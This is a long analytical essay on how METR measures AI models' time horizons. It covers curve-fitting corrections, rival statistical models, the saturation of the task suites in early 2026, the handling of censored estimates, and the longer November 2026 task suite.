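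Barry was surprised that critics paid so little attention to the tasks that have only estimated completion times. For models with horizons of many hours, the guesses of METR's researchers matter more than the speed or pay of the experts it hired, and consistently guessing too high or too low would change the slope. METR could check for this bias in the tasks that have both an estimate and a measured time. But someone finished those tasks, and the guesses may be wrong in a different way for tasks that nobody finished.

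## The same runs, a different curve: corrections and rival statistical fits

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which shortened the newest models' 50% horizons by up to 20% even though the runs had not changed. Fitting other reasonable curves to the same passes and fails shortens recent horizons by up to 35%. The doubling time depends less on the choice of fit. Jonas Moss analysed the TH1.1 data with a quite different statistical model and got 4.3 months, which matches METR's 131 days. The data are not enough to tell whether growth is exponential or faster.

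### A penalty that flattened the curves

METR fits each model's curve by maximum likelihood: it picks the horizon and slope that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Until March 2026, as METR explains in its study of modelling assumptions, the calculation also subtracted a penalty for steepness. It maximised

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. Statisticians call such a penalty regularization. It pulls a coefficient towards zero unless the data strongly support a larger value, which is useful when a model has many coefficients and could otherwise fit noise. A time-horizon curve has only two parameters, and a slope of zero would mean that task length makes no difference to success, so there was little reason to pull the slope that way. METR now sets C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

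The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show the penalty's effect. Wikipedia's *METR* recorded the model's horizons in February 2026 as 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. After the correction, they were 11 hours 59 minutes and 1 hour 10 minutes. Since two points determine a logistic curve, we can calculate from these horizons that the log-odds of success fell by 0.37 per doubling of task length before the correction and 0.41 after it.

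The two curves cross at a task length of about 2 hours 40 minutes, where both predict 71% success. On longer tasks the flatter curve is higher, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. On shorter tasks it is lower, so it reaches 80% at a shorter task length. For a weak model, which fails most of the suite, the curves cross at a success rate below 50%, so flattening shortens the 50% horizon instead. Across its models, METR found that the penalty had shortened the 50% horizons of weak models, lengthened those of strong ones and made little difference in between. It had also shortened 80% horizons generally, and those of the earlier models changed most.

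An error that shortens old horizons and lengthens new ones makes the doubling time look too short. The correction to Opus 4.6 changes the doubling time since GPT-4 from 136 days to 141, and since Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 90 days to 97. Lengthening GPT-4's horizon would increase the doubling time since GPT-4 slightly more.

METR published doubling times of 165 days on TH1 and 131 days on TH1.1 in January, before the correction. Since the same penalty applied to both suites, it is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the two doubling times.

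### How failures on easy tasks lengthen a horizon

After finding one mistake, METR checked how much its other modelling choices mattered. Alexander Barry tried eleven alternatives to the corrected curve, and most of them produced shorter 50% horizons and longer 80% horizons for recent models.

The main reason is that models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them. If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the logistic curve would predict about one failure in 3,000 runs on tasks that take a person four seconds. Maximum likelihood fitting heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions, so even a few failures on such tasks make the fitted curve flatter. At the fitted slope of 0.41, it predicts one failure in about 250 runs. But the same slope applies to long tasks, where a flatter curve moves the 50% point to a longer task length. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than about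 30 hours to constrain the curve there.

Barry demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The same change did not greatly affect any other model's 50% horizon, probably because Opus 4.6 was closest to the upper limit of the task suite.

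A 50% horizon can therefore shrink when a model improves, and so can an 80% horizon. In its January note on limitations, METR explains that a curve with two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at tasks it solves only 20% of the time, the curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall.

Barry's alternatives deal with failures on easy tasks in several ways. One caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, since research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 attempts. Another uses a curve with much thicker tails than the logistic. Others minimise squared error, which penalises confident mistakes less, or use splines and moving averages, which assume no particular formula.

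For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave time-horizon estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Estimates for other models generally varied less. Almost all the estimates fell within METR's published confidence intervals, but those intervals are wide enough that this is a weak test.

Removing METR's task weights changed horizons by less than 10%. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

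### One slope for every model

To see which curve predicts best, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each model's curve to the rest, and tested the predictions on the missing family. Leaving out single tasks would have made the test too easy, because tasks in the same family can be nearly alike. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best on both measures of error. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more noise than information.

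The old penalty pulled every slope towards zero. Barry pulled them towards their average instead, and the predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, until all the slopes were equal.

With a common slope, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 8.4. If GPT-4's horizon stayed at four minutes, the doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would be 152 days instead of 141. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon stayed at one hour, the doubling time from that model to Opus 4.6 would be 113 days instead of 97. These figures are rough because a common slope also changes the earlier horizons, and Barry's study does not report doubling times. But they suggest that the choice of curve affects the one-year trend more than the three-year trend.

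The common-slope adjustment largely overlaps with the correction for noise in the human times. When Barry applied his noise correction to four of the curves, the estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. The common-slope estimate fell by only 6%, while the other three fell by more than a third. Subtracting 30% for the slope and another 36% for the noise would therefore count much of the same error twice.

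A common slope also forces the 50% and 80% horizons to double at the same rate, because the ratio between them depends only on the slope. With separate slopes, the ratio can vary from model to model. Before the March correction, the 50% horizon was 5.7 times the 80% horizon for GPT-4 and 13.8 times for Opus 4.6, which could be read as reliability falling behind. The correction alone reduced the ratio for Opus 4.6 to 10.3, and the better predictions from a common slope suggest that some of the remaining difference is noise.

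### A curve that bends

A curve with the same slope for every AI model still assumes that each doubling of task length makes success harder by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They started from the common-slope curve because it beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

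Their first alternative replaces log₂(t) with a flexible function of it:

logit p = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Each AI model has its own α, but all models share β and f. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a monotone spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces that never turns downwards. Barry had also tried monotone splines, but they did no better than the common-slope curve. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because he fitted a separate spline to each model, which left little data for each, whereas they pooled the data from all 26 models.

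Their second alternative comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. A student's raw score depends on which questions were in the exam, so item response theory puts students and questions on one scale, where the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. METR's method is close to a special case in which human time alone determines a task's difficulty.

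Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty vary around what human time predicts:

logit p = α − β · θ

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

Here θ is the difficulty of a task. The family effect accounts for related tasks that are all unusually easy or hard, and the task effect accounts for what is specific to one task. Nguyen and Fithian calculate the success rate on tasks of a given length by averaging over the distribution of difficulties at that length.

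The second statistical model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to have the same result. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI model on one task would be all passes or all fails, but in METR's data 83% are. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than single runs on six tasks would, so the statistical model gives the repeats less weight.

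Nguyen and Fithian tested both alternatives on task families left out of the fitting, using four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. Both predicted better than the common-slope curve on all 12 resulting measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AI models the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance, so the case for the alternatives depends on the pooled results.

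The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 15-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 4-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

Nguyen and Fithian do not explain why the curve flattens there. Part of the reason may be that people spend time reading instructions, which could make simple tasks take them as long as harder ones. Human times would then be a poor measure of how hard those tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian assume the human times are correct and do not test this possibility.

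### Did the flat stretch produce the speed-up?

The leading models' time horizons passed through this range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI released o1 with a horizon of just under 40 minutes. The flat stretch could in principle make the pace of progress appear to change when it had not.

Suppose difficulty rises by one unit per doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only a quarter of a unit per doubling. Suppose the ability of the leading models rises by one unit every five months. Going from 2 minutes to 30 is almost four doublings but only about one unit of difficulty, so the horizon would cross that range in about five months. After that, it would double every five months. The plot would show a burst of growth and then a slowdown, even though ability had risen steadily throughout.

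In METR's plot, by contrast, the horizon doubled every 183 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 97 days from there to Opus 4.6. Growth was slower while models were crossing the flat stretch and faster once they reached tasks where extra length does make work harder for AI, so the flat stretch cannot have caused the acceleration.

The redrawn series supports this conclusion. Nguyen and Fithian plotted their new horizons over METR's, and the two differ mainly between 2 and 30 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the fitted success curves nearly coincide, so horizon growth since the start of 2025 is about the same with a bent curve as with a straight one.

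Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI model's estimated ability, α, which does not require converting difficulty back into human time. After they shifted and stretched the ability scale to match METR's log horizons as closely as possible, the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. Shifting and stretching cannot create or remove a bend in the trend, so the acceleration on METR's plot is also present in the estimated abilities. The rescaled abilities do not independently confirm the doubling time, however, because Nguyen and Fithian chose the amount of stretching to fit METR's figures.

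This close match also shows that METR's estimates in the flat stretch follow ability more closely than they follow human time, because METR fits a straight line to the whole suite and that line does not bend there. Nguyen and Fithian argue that such estimates are still useful but should not strictly be called time horizons. They add that the match was partly luck, since a more strongly bent f would have prevented it.

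A doubling time that starts inside the flat stretch remains less certain than one that starts above it. If GPT-4's true horizon were two minutes instead of four, the doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would be 125 days instead of 141. If the horizon were eight minutes, the doubling time would be 163 days. METR's trend since 2023 and its trend since 2024 both start in this range.

A straight line through the flat part probably makes the shortest tasks there look too easy and the longest ones too hard. Correcting this would shorten horizons of three or four minutes and lengthen those of 15 or 20 minutes. Growth during 2023 and 2024 would then look faster, so the later speed-up in human time would look smaller.

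Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the observed exponential growth, and their fits do not use release dates. But they see no reason why the nearly straight relationship between task length and difficulty found so far should continue for longer tasks. If difficulty levels off again beyond 30 hours, horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in the models, and a logistic fit would not show this in advance.

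### Exponential growth or something faster

METR's straight-line trend assumes exponential growth. On its time-horizon page, METR justifies this by citing the 2025 paper, in which an exponential fitted the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did. Linear growth adds the same number of minutes each year, and hyperbolic growth becomes infinite at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because an S-curve fitted only to its early part can level off almost anywhere.

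This comparison rules out some extreme alternatives, but it predates most of the fast growth since 2024 and does not test milder forms of acceleration. Moss tested these in February 2026 in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. He used item response theory to estimate model abilities, task difficulties and the trend over time together, instead of in METR's two stages. He also gave each task its own discrimination, a measure of how sharply success on it separates strong models from weak ones.

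He fitted four shapes to the growth of ability on a scale where a straight line means exponential growth in horizons. The quadratic curve accelerates steadily, the power law can either accelerate or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off. All four predicted held-out results about equally well. Their forecasts of when the 50% horizon will reach one month and 125 years are very different, with 95% intervals in brackets:

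| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential) | September 2028 [March 2028 – May 2029] | July 2032 [June 2031 – October 2033] |
| Quadratic | November 2027 [March 2027 – October 2028] | December 2029 [July 2028 – March 2032] |
| Power law | January 2028 [May 2027 – January 2029] | June 2030 [December 2028 – January 2033] |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

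The exponential and quadratic forecasts are ten months apart for a one-month horizon and more than two and a half years apart for a 125-year horizon. Moss concludes that a forecaster's prior beliefs about the shape matter a great deal. He also warns that his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

The fitted power law bent upwards, so Moss found no support for growth slower than exponential, apart from the possibility of a future ceiling. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data barely changed his prior estimate of that date.

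Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of these shapes would probably fit the early years badly. He expected a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit best. Moss then combined TH1 and TH1.1 and refitted all four shapes to the longer series. Their scores were again close, but none of the smooth curves fit a visible kink around mid-2024 well. Moss thinks the early models are of little use for forecasting.

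A line with one bend is a natural way to describe such a kink. Moss skipped it because his programs took too long to run, but Korenblit fitted it in a later reply. The bend came in early 2024, and the line was almost eight times as steep afterward. When Korenblit weighted the bent and straight lines' forecasts so that together they predicted the data as well as possible, the bent line got 64% of the weight. He called this "a lean, not a clear win", because the two lines fitted almost equally well.

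The early part of the bent line is nearly flat, and the TH1.1 horizons of the two GPT-4 versions from 2023 are likewise almost equal. Those horizons are in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found the largest errors. The evidence that the later part is steep is stronger than the evidence that it differs from the early part, because the difference depends on a few models whose horizons are hard to measure.

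Assuming exponential growth, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. METR's January estimate of 131 days is also 4.3 months, even though METR fitted a separate slope to each model, included the faulty penalty and estimated the trend in two stages. This agreement suggests that the estimate doesn't depend much on the statistical method. But Moss used METR's tasks, human times and runs, so any bias in those would affect both estimates.

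### How far off are the 80% horizons?

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. In his model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. He therefore distinguishes the typical horizon, the length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, from the marginal horizon, where it has that chance on a task of that length picked at random.

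Suppose a model solves one-hour tasks of average difficulty 80% of the time. Suppose also that equal numbers of one-hour tasks are average, much easier and much harder, with the easier and harder ones three units of log-odds from the average. The model's success rates are then 80%, 99% and 17%, which average 65%. The average falls below 80% because easier tasks can raise the success rate by at most 20 points, while harder ones can lower it by far more. To average 80% across all three kinds, the model needs tasks shorter than an hour. At 50% the gains and losses balance, so the horizon for tasks of average difficulty is the same as the horizon for all tasks.

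For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's original figure was about 15 minutes. He initially assumed that METR was calculating the typical horizon, and he said the marginal one was what mattered in practice.

Kwa agreed about which horizon matters but said that METR's figure was closer to the marginal one. METR fits its curve to every run on every task near a given length, so the hard tasks pull the curve down without a separate term for difficulty. For what Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, Moss estimated a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Barry made the same point as Kwa. Moss conceded that METR's method does not give the typical horizon, but he did not think it gave the marginal one either, because it does not explicitly average over the spread of difficulties.

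Barry had built his own Bayesian model, which calculates the marginal horizon. It gave recent leading models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were several times shorter. Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times are guesses. Moss's model treats a bad guess as a real difference in difficulty, which widens the spread and shortens the marginal horizon. Barry measured the spread separately for tasks that people had completed, and he used only those tasks to define the horizon.

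Later work by Nguyen and Fithian supports METR and Barry on this point. Their second model also averages over the spread of difficulties, so it gives marginal success rates. For the strongest AI models, its curves are almost the same as the ordinary common-slope curves, which would be impossible if ignoring the spread made 80% horizons ten times too long. Nguyen and Fithian let the spread vary with task length, which may explain part of the difference from Moss. An error of about a factor of two is still possible, since several of Barry's alternative curves lengthened recent 80% horizons by up to that much.

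Even if Moss were right, the trend would change little, because the gap between his two horizons is roughly the same for every model. Using the marginal horizon therefore shifts the trend's level but not its slope. With exponential growth, it delays the projected date of a one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. With quadratic growth, the delay is 11 months.

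## When the tasks became too easy: the estimates of early 2026

By early 2026, the leading models could solve most of the longest tasks in TH1.1, so METR could no longer tell how long their time horizons were. Its corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR reported only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The series of estimates then stopped until METR introduced longer tasks in November.

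### What saturation does to a time horizon

On an ordinary benchmark, saturation makes scores bunch near the top. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in subjects from genetics to law. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024. They can't score much higher without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

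A time horizon has no maximum. METR estimates it by locating the 50% point between the tasks a model passes and the longer ones it fails. If the model fails very few tasks, the data still show that its horizon is long, but they set only a weak upper limit on it.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon (hours) | Upper bound ÷ estimate | Estimate ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4.8 [1.8–20] | 4.2 | 2.7 |
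| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 5.3 [2.8–12] | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 12 [5.3–66] | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | TH1.1 | at least 16 | – | – |

The long tasks added in January 2026 roughly halved the upper ratio for Opus 4.5. The ratio for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, was higher than Opus 4.5's had been before the tasks were added. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The upper bound on the model's time horizon is more than twice the length of the longest task in METR's suite, which takes people about 30 hours.

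The upper bound is so high because of how METR calculates the interval. It draws task families at random, with repeats, and refits the curve each time. TH1.1 has 79 families, and a draw misses any particular one about 37% of the time. If failures in three families keep a model's fitted horizon low, about one draw in twenty omits all three and produces a much higher horizon. Only one draw in forty lies above the upper end of a 95% interval, so these draws are enough to set it.

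### The effect of one more solved task

A small example shows how much a time-horizon estimate can depend on a single task. Suppose a suite has 20 four-hour tasks and only five 16-hour tasks, and a model solves 15 of the four-hour tasks. With two task lengths, a logistic curve with a free slope passes exactly through both success rates. If the model solves two of the five long tasks, the log-odds of success fall from 1.10 to −0.41 over two doublings of task length, a slope of 0.75 per doubling, and the curve crosses 50% at 11 hours. The last column of the table keeps the slope fixed at 0.75.

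| 16-hour tasks solved | Horizon, free slope | Horizon, slope fixed at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 7.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 2 of 5 | 11 hours | 11 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 36 hours | 13.4 hours |
| 4 of 5 | none | 16.5 hours |

When the curve's slope is free to vary, one more success more than triples the horizon, while one fewer reduces it by a third. With two more successes, the model's measured success rate is higher on 16-hour tasks than on four-hour ones, so the curve never falls to 50%. If the suite had twenty 16-hour tasks, solving nine instead of eight would raise the model's horizon only from 11 hours to 12.9.

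METR's results should fall between the two columns, because each model has its own slope but many shorter tasks help determine it. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

Running the model more times on the same tasks would help little, because Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs on one task usually all pass or all fail. When a model newly solves a long task, its passes on that task therefore often go from zero to six, which has the full effect shown in the example.

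### Fourteen tasks and the labs' training

The same weakness had appeared in 2025 at shorter lengths, because TH1 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. *How to game the METR plot* traced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon to a few of them. The model passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. It failed all six tasks between two and four hours long, which came mostly from cybersecurity contests, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

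Small differences in total score also become large differences in horizon. One commenter noted that Opus 4.5 had solved about 75% of the suite, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. The five-point gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 is eight or nine tasks in a suite of 170. Another commenter compared success rates within separate bands of task length and roughly estimated that Opus 4.5 was one or two months ahead of the trend, compared with four and a half months when judged by its horizon.

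The post also argued that METR's choice of a logistic curve almost guarantees an exponential trend. The replies largely refuted this. A METR employee fitted a deliberately crude alternative curve and still got exponential growth. The employee attributed the trend to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores on the tasks rising at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter estimated success separately around each task length, without assuming any overall curve, and got wider intervals but a similar trend.

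The objection about training is harder to dismiss. METR had published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, and many of those between one and a half and three and a half hours long are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could train on similar problems. The post argues that AI companies want these skills for their own reasons, so METR's suite measures exactly what they are working on and its trend may not carry over to other work. It does not accuse anyone of training on such problems to improve their position on METR's plot.

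If so, the gains on METR's tasks are real, but other kinds of work may be improving more slowly. The slope of METR's trend would overstate general progress only if companies had increasingly concentrated on such tasks. That is plausible for 2025, but nobody in the discussion measured it. The post's evidence is the overlap in topics. It also includes a guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the two-to-four-hour tasks because Anthropic avoided training on cybersecurity.

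When METR removed the public tasks, most horizons shortened by only 5–10%, but this does not settle the question either. The check can detect memorised solutions, but it could miss the effect of training on similar problems, which would help with the private tasks too. A more direct test would compare horizon growth on the cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks with growth on the rest of the suite, though each part would have even fewer long tasks.

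A co-author of METR's original paper replied that the small number of tasks and their limited variety were among the top reasons people over-interpret time horizons. Other commenters defended the exponential trend, citing six years of data and similar trends on other benchmarks. But one reply noted that the long trend is weak evidence about whether growth has recently sped up, and that the recent estimates rest on the fewest tasks.

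### "At least 16 hours"

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page on May 8, 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Only five tasks in the suite are that long. The Decoder quotes METR as calling measurements in this range "unstable and less meaningful" than those with better task coverage. METR therefore gives no precise estimates above 16 hours.

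The version METR tested was also an earlier checkpoint of the model Anthropic launched on April 7, and Barry describes that checkpoint as notably less capable. The lower limit still holds for the launched model if that model is better, but it may be far below the model's true horizon.

Other evidence suggested a longer horizon. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Among earlier models, this score predicted the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon with an R² above 0.99. The relationship implied horizons of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview and 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. The 40-hour figure extrapolates well beyond the horizons used to fit the relationship, and METR's suite could not have confirmed it.

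*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also judged that the horizon of Mythos Preview probably exceeded 40 hours. Anthropic had reported that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks chosen by the developer are weak evidence, and they may be easier or harder than METR's tasks.

A suite can still measure a model's 80% horizon when its tasks are too short to measure the 50% horizon. The same index predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, well within the range of METR's tasks. However, the 80% horizon depends more on the choice of curve than the 50% horizon does.

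### The gap from May to November

Mythos Preview was the last point METR added to the series on TH1.1. In August, METR's page listed three recent models without time horizons: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR's June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR treated cheating that it considered none of them robust.

METR continued to test models in other ways. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The tasks included a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a test of conceptual reasoning. Like METR's short evaluations of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, this evaluation helped METR judge risk but did not add an estimate to the time-horizon series.

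Longer tasks were the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, or $32,000 for METR's usual four attempts. Few experienced programmers can also take several weeks away from their jobs. In January, Cotra had expected the leading 50% horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, she expected more than 100 hours and doubted that her colleagues at METR could build suitable tasks fast enough to measure it.

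METR says that it has limited capacity, may skip releases, and publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the figure. A model could therefore be missing from a trend because METR's staff were busy or because its horizon was too long to measure. The first kind of omission only loses data, but the second removes a high point. METR has not said which reason applied to Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, so it isn't safe to assume that their horizons were typical of the models it did measure.

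### Fitting a trend when some horizons are unknown

Suppose the underlying trend starts at one hour and doubles every four months. Every four months for two years, two models come out, one with twice the trend's horizon and one with half. Of the 14 models, four have horizons above 16 hours. The way an analyst handles those four determines the doubling time:

| Treatment of horizons above 16 hours | Doubling time of the fitted line |
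|---|---|
| Enter the true values | 4.0 months |
| Leave the models out | 5.0 months |
| Enter each as exactly 16 hours | 5.7 months |
| Enter readings that are twice the true values | 3.4 months |

Leaving out the high values flattens the line because it removes the stronger models first, so the later part of the line reflects only weak models while the early part reflects both strong and weak ones. Entering "at least 16" as 16 flattens the line even more, because the newest points are then all at 16 and progress seems to stall.

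Keeping the raw readings can have the opposite effect, making the trend line too steep if readings above the limit are too high on average. Long horizons tend to be overestimated because errors in the human times inflate the top of the range and because an extra success can lengthen a horizon far more than an extra failure shortens it. Readings above the limit are also so noisy that a single one can change the recent trend substantially.

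An analyst who wants a simple line can end it at the date when leading models first reach the limit and drop every later model, whatever its horizon. In the example, a line through the models from before month 16 has the correct doubling time of four months, but it provides no evidence about later progress.

A better method uses what is known about the later models. Statisticians call an "at least" value a censored observation. For an ordinary point, the fit considers how close the line comes to the reading. For a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it considers only how probable such a result would be if the line were right:

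P(horizon ≥ 16 hours) = Φ((m − log₂ 16)/σ)

Here m is the line's prediction for log₂ of the horizon in hours, σ is the typical scatter around the line in doublings, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a scatter of one doubling, a line that predicts eight hours gives the observation a probability of 16%, while one that predicts 64 hours gives it 98%. The observation is therefore evidence against lines that are too low, but it does little to distinguish between higher ones.

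The estimate for Mythos Preview, a horizon of at least 16 hours, barely constrains the recent trend. Anthropic launched the model about two months after Opus 4.6. If the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is right, the 16-hour bound rules out only doubling times longer than about 145 days over those two months. TH1.1's 131-day doubling time would give 16.5 hours, and the 97-day doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 would give about 18, so the bound is consistent with both.

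Uncertainty about Mythos Preview's horizon affects the estimated doubling time less over longer periods. The doubling time from GPT-4 (four minutes, March 2023) to Mythos Preview is 142 days if Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours and 121 days if it was 40 hours. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet (one hour, February 2025), it is 102 days if the horizon was 16 hours and 76 days if it was 40.

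## The November 2026 suite of longer tasks

METR resumed its time-horizon series on November 20, 2026, when it added much longer tasks, called Time Horizon 2 (TH2), to TH1.1. Leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days. On TH1.1, METR had found doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The 110-day figure therefore means growth has sped up if it covers models since 2023, but slowed if it covers only those since 2024. Other published estimates fit a start in 2023 or 2025 better than one in 2024. If the start is 2023, the change from 131 days is about what we would expect if horizons had kept growing at their 2025 pace.

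According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the technology news site The Information reported both the working week and the 3.6 months. The report named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of the models that had reached a week.

### Longer tasks, mostly with estimated times

METR estimates that the new tasks take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review.

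Tasks this long are hard to build under METR's definition of a task. METR's time-horizon page says that a task should be a coherent piece of work that nobody could easily split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In METR's example of a long task, someone debugs a complex system, and each fix reveals new problems that only a person who knows what has already been tried can understand. The definition rules out the easiest way to make a week-long task, which would be to string together short tasks that METR has already timed.

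Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. This was already true of the longest tasks in TH1.1, but it mattered only for the last few models. A horizon of a working week depends almost entirely on tasks of that length.

Errors in METR's time estimates for the week-long tasks could have a large effect on the doubling time. A 50% horizon of one working week is 40 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour, so the horizon has since doubled 5.3 times, which takes 585 days at 110 days per doubling. If METR's estimates are twice as long as they should be, the true horizon is 20 hours, and the same 585 days contain only 4.3 doublings, one every 135 days. If the estimates are half as long as they should be, the true horizon is 80 hours and the doubling time is 93 days. A twofold error in either direction therefore produces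 almost the whole range between METR's two earlier trends.

These mistakes affect the doubling time less when the trend covers a longer period. For a trend that starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, they would change a doubling time of 110 days to 123 or 99 days.

Adding longer tasks should also change some of the older estimates. Barry found that the longest listed times in TH1.1 were probably too long on the whole, which inflated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. In TH2, tasks of 8 to 30 hours are no longer at the top of the range, so that model's horizon should be less inflated. Week-long horizons may now be inflated in the same way, unless the suite contains many tasks much longer than a week. If only the newest models' horizons were inflated, the doubling time would look too short.

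### Linking the new tasks to the old ones

To put old and new models on one trend, METR needs to know how the older models would do on the new tasks. It hardly needs to run the weakest models to find out. If GPT-4 has a four-minute horizon and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, it would succeed on a 40-hour task about once in 250 attempts. METR could record failures on such tasks without running them, with almost no effect on GPT-4's horizon.

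That shortcut would not work for models from late 2025 onwards. Assuming the same slope, Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is just over five hours, would solve about 15% of 40-hour tasks. For Opus 4.6, the published horizon of 12 hours and the flatter slope of 0.41 imply 33%. Counting all these runs as failures would shorten both horizons and make later growth look faster than it was.

Running Opus 4.6 on the new tasks would also test its old horizon estimate. Using a common slope for all models, Barry found a horizon of about 8.4 hours. If that is right and the slope is 0.6, Opus 4.6 should solve about 21% of 40-hour tasks instead of 33%. With twenty such tasks, it would solve about four instead of seven, a difference too small to show which estimate is right. METR would need to combine results from tasks of several lengths.

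The new results suggest that horizons measured on longer tasks may be shorter than extrapolations from TH1.1 implied. One such extrapolation, from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 40.3 hours in April 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out at least three months later, since it followed GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June. If the leading horizon had doubled every 110 days from 40.3 hours in April, it would have reached about 70 hours by the start of July and 170 by METR's update.

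GPT-6 Astra's horizon of "about a work week" is well below that range. The comparison is rough because the figure is loose and the two models come from different companies. The gap could mean that the index overstated Mythos Preview's horizon. The new tasks could also be harder for AI than their length would suggest, based on TH1.1. If they are, adding them lowers the newest horizons most and makes the doubling time longer than it would be with easier long tasks.

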